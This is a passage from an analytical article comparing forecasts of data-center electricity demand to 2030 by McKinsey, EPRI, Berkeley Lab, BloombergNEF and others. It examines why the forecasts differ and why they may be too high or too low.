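Even the highest growth rate on McKinsey's 2023 chart would have given only 45 GW in 2030, and 15 percent a year, the fastest growth in EPRI's May 2024 scenarios, only 52 GW. Getting from 17 GW in 2022 to McKinsey's latest forecast of 121 GW requires much faster growth:

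(121 / 17)^(1/8) ≈ 1.278

That is growth of nearly 28 percent a year, more than double the highest rate on the chart. McKinsey may have counted capacity more broadly by 2026, but even the 80 GW it forecast in 2024 would have required growth of 21 percent a year. A somewhat higher forecast in 2023 would still have been far too low.

To test the other explanation, we need to convert the 2023 forecast to a worldwide figure, because McKinsey's split between AI and other computing is worldwide. If the US share stayed at 40 percent, 35 GW in the United States would mean about 88 GW worldwide in 2030. McKinsey's *Data center demands*, which charts results from the company's April 2025 model, gives 219 GW for that year, with 156 GW for AI and 64 GW for everything else (the figures are rounded). That total is about 131 GW higher than the 2023 forecast implied. AI accounts for more than the whole difference,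 since without it the later total would be 24 GW lower than the 2023 forecast implied.

This result doesn't depend much on the 40 percent share. If McKinsey expected the US share to rise, its forecast implied less demand elsewhere, but the share would have to exceed 55 percent for non-AI demand to also be higher than forecast.

McKinsey's definition of AI demand is a bigger problem. If the US had 40 percent of world demand in 2022, its 17 GW implies 42.5 GW worldwide. McKinsey's later model has only 38 GW of non-AI demand worldwide in 2025. Ordinary computing probably didn't shrink in those three years, so McKinsey seems to have moved some existing demand into the AI category. It attributes 44 of the world's 82 GW in 2025 to AI, or 54 percent. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts AI at 15 to 25 percent of US data centers' electricity use. Capacity and electricity use are different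 measures, but the gap is large.

If AI made up only 25 percent of worldwide demand in 2025, and non-AI demand grew about 11 percent a year, as McKinsey expects, non-AI demand would reach about 104 GW in 2030. That is 16 GW more than the 2023 forecast implied. AI would still account for almost 90 percent of the shortfall.

Generative AI alone explains less of the shortfall. In 2024, McKinsey expected it to make up around 40 percent of total demand in 2030, or about 88 of 219 GW. That would account for two-thirds of the shortfall. The rest would come from other kinds of AI, some of which companies were already using in 2022.

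The comparison so far is between two McKinsey forecasts, but Berkeley Lab's figures for the United States support a similar conclusion. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55 percent of data centers' electricity in 2030. That leaves about 292 TWh for everything else, including the cooling and network equipment that AI servers need, which is slightly less than a constant 35 GW would use. They also expect little growth in the number of conventional servers, from fewer than 27 million in 2024 to 29.6 million in 2030.

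AI may be slowing the growth of other computing. Companies have limited money and electricity, and might have bought more conventional servers if they weren't buying so many AI chips. In that case, McKinsey's 2023 forecast may have been about right for a world without the AI boom.

### How later forecasters work

In McKinsey's 2024 scenarios, worldwide demand grows by 19 to 22 percent a year, reaching between 171 and 219 GW in 2030, though a less likely scenario reaches 298 GW. McKinsey attributes the range to uncertainty about how fast companies will adopt AI, which chips they will use and how much power those chips will draw. Such a forecast can include uses that don't yet exist at scale, but nobody can measure adoption in advance.

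In 2026, McKinsey modeled three scenarios for the United States, in which demand grows faster than the current trend, in line with it or more slowly. It calls demand through 2030 "relatively certain" in all three, citing announced projects, secured grid connections and companies' spending plans. That seems overconfident, since McKinsey had raised its 2030 forecast by about half in less than two years.

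Smith and colleagues start from equipment shipments, so they don't have to predict what people will do with AI. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The low end combines all of their low assumptions and the high end all of their high ones, so both are less likely than results near the middle. Assuming 15 percent fewer AI chips are shipped lowers the central estimate to 578 TWh, and assuming AI servers last four years instead of five lowers it to 590 TWh.

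The weak point is the shipment forecasts, which Smith and colleagues buy from market-research firms. Manufacturers' orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, even though expected revenue has risen, because the chips are becoming more powerful and expensive. Smith and colleagues also assume that all custom AI chips, such as Google's, are installed in the United States, because they have no data on the chips' locations. And they don't model shortages of grid power, which could delay the chips' use.

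Early in 2025, the International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method and projected about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues projected. Berkeley Lab's forecasts have been steadier. Its new central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range it published in December 2024.

EPRI instead counts data-center projects and assumes that different shares of them will be running by 2030, depending on how far along they are:

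| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

In these scenarios, data centers use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030. EPRI also expresses the range as 56 to 132 GW of computing equipment. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, an EPRI presentation (Scott, 2026), gives 45 to 94 GW, which matches the average power that data centers would draw over the year.

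A count of projects misses any that companies haven't announced yet and can include many they will never build. EPRI's projections rose by about 60 percent between 2024 and 2026, mainly because of projects that developers had announced or started building in the previous 18 months. Even a data center that opens on time may take years to fill, and its peak demand is typically well below its advertised capacity.

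### BloombergNEF's revisions

The research firm BloombergNEF also counts projects, then uses past build rates to estimate how many will open. Its forecasts have changed more than any of the others. In April 2025, it expected about 78 GW of US data-center demand by 2035. In December, it raised that by 36 percent to 106 GW, according to Axios' *The data center boom upwardly revised* (2025). *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the forecast had reached 194 GW by July 2026, about 2.5 times the April 2025 figure.

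BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW for 2030, up 52 percent from the December forecast. The December figure must have been about 78 GW, which is what BloombergNEF had forecast for 2035 eight months earlier.

Other figures from the July outlook come from a second scenario, based on expected sales of AI chips. It estimates the capacity that data centers would need to run all of those chips if nothing else limited construction, and BloombergNEF uses it as an upper bound. Utility Dive reports that the two scenarios differ by 42 GW in 2030, which puts the chip-based one at about 160 GW. The gap grows to 63 GW by 2033.

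Utility Dive describes the chip-based figure for 2033, 207 GW, as total US demand. BloombergNEF describes it as capacity *added* between 2023 and 2033, which fits the project-based forecast better. That forecast is 63 GW lower, at 144 GW. If 144 GW were total capacity, the United States would add only 26 GW between 2030 and 2033, then 50 GW in the next two years. Growth would be much steadier if the 144 GW were in addition to 2023 capacity.

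| US forecast | Main evidence | 2030 forecast | Range or alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | AI adoption, announced projects and spending plans | 121 GW of IT load | scenarios diverge mainly after 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues | equipment shipments | 649 TWh | 521–843 TWh |
| EPRI | projects by stage | 13% of US electricity (medium scenario) | 380–790 TWh, or 56–132 GW of IT capacity |
| BloombergNEF | projects and past build rates | 118 GW | about 160 GW, based on chip sales |

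Some of these forecasts are fairly close once converted to the same unit. In EPRI's scenarios, average power draw is about 68 to 77 percent of IT capacity. At those ratios, Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh would correspond to roughly 96 to 108 GW of IT capacity, not far below McKinsey's and BloombergNEF's forecasts. But those two forecasts both rely partly on announced projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

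Other forecasts are further apart. According to Utility Dive, the highest and lowest published estimates of US capacity in 2030 are about 100 GW apart, and S&P Global expects more than 180 GW. S&P's low case of about 755 TWh for North America is above Smith and colleagues' central US figure, though the S&P figure includes cryptocurrency mining. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centers will need 10 percent of US power generation in 2030, or 14 percent if demand grows faster. Smith and colleagues' central figure is 11.8 percent of US electricity use.

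### Could today's forecasts be too high?

Developers have asked for far more electricity than they will use. McKinsey found that requests to connect large power users to the grid add up to nine times the new demand it expects by 2030. Developers often submit the same project in several places to see which utility can supply it first, and some want a grid connection mainly so they can sell the site. Even contracted and high-confidence projects add up to twice McKinsey's forecast.

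Such requests can disappear quickly, as they did at the utility AEP Ohio. Its *Data Center Tariff*, which took effect in July 2025, requires developers to pay up to $100,000 for a study of each large project. They must then sign long contracts with minimum charges based on as much as 85 percent of the capacity they reserve. Companies without strong finances must also provide collateral worth half of those charges.

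Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had cited more than 30 GW of interest. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers requested studies for 13 GW and signed contracts for 5.64 GW. This explains why BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes a drop from 30 to 13 GW and McKinsey describes one from 30 to 5.64 GW. McKinsey mislabels the contracted 5.64 GW as "requested capacity".

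Real demand may have fallen by less than the drop suggests. The head of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association says in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that AEP Ohio never used the 30 GW for planning and hadn't reduced its actual forecast. Some developers may also have taken their projects to other states. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for another 12.2 GW before the tariff, which brings its total to nearly 18 GW, compared with a combined peak demand from its customers of 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years.

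Inflated requests would matter most for forecasters who counted them in full. EPRI leaves out at least 70 percent of projects in early planning, and BloombergNEF discounts its list using past build rates. But past rates may be a poor guide to current projects. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the July outlook, acknowledges in Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* that the assumed build rates could be "too generous".

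BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 looks especially doubtful given how long projects take. BloombergNEF says it raised the forecast mainly because developers announced another 101 GW of projects after December 2025. Most of that capacity comes from developers other than hyperscalers, and these developers take an average of 8.4 years from the start of planning to completion. At that pace, a project started in 2026 would open in about 2034. Some developers had probably been planning for years before announcing their projects, and BloombergNEF says timelines are getting shorter, but these two factors would have to make a large difference for many of the projects to open by 2030.

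Electricity supply could also hold construction back. Going from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030 means adding about 14 GW a year. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in a year. Developers have announced 124 GW of gas plants at data centers to fill the gap, but only a small share is under construction.

Local opposition is growing too. Developers postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026 because of community action, according to McKinsey. By July, 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans on data-center development, although nearly half of those efforts had failed. New York then became the first state to impose such a ban, for up to a year. A delay of a year or two matters more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for 2035, because many postponed projects could still open by 2035.

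These obstacles limit how much companies can build, but demand for computing could also be lower than forecast. In a survey that McKinsey cites, only about a third of respondents said their companies were scaling up AI, and 39 percent reported a measurable effect on earnings. McKinsey also notes that some AI companies are expanding with heavy debt or negative cash flow. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* described investors' worries that AI hadn't yet proved profitable enough to justify the spending.

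McKinsey replies that the largest buyers are profitable and that much of the new capacity already has customers under contract. It also argues that the country could use new power plants for other purposes if AI demand slowed, unlike the fiber-optic cables that companies overbuilt in the early 2000s. That is a reason to worry less about wasted investment in electricity, but it doesn't make the demand forecast more likely to be right.

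More efficient chips and software could also reduce the need for power. EPRI says that efficiency gains have moderated growth in the past but may not keep up with AI in the near term. This is because cheaper computing leads people to use more of it, and newer uses such as video and AI agents need a lot of computing. Smith and colleagues also expect the growth in computing to outweigh the savings. Efficiency could still improve more than either group expects, and Smith and colleagues leave technological breakthroughs out of their scenarios.

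Recent battery orders suggest that hyperscalers still intend to build. Martucci (2026), in *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%*, reported in October that their interest in batteries at or near data centers had turned into firm orders during the year. An order is a stronger commitment than a request for a grid connection, though some of the batteries could be for existing data centers.

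So far, forecasts have continued to be too low. US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16 percent higher than BloombergNEF had forecast. S&P Global put 2025 demand at 64.4 GW, including cooling and cryptocurrency mining, compared with the 58 GW it had predicted that June. Forecasters now include AI, so they are unlikely to repeat McKinsey's largest mistake, but errors of 10 percent or more within a year leave little reason to trust any single figure for 2030. Even if the newer forecasts turn out to be much too high, McKinsey's could still be too low. EPRI's low scenario has 56 GW of computing equipment in the United States in 2030, 60 percent more than McKinsey predicted in 2023.
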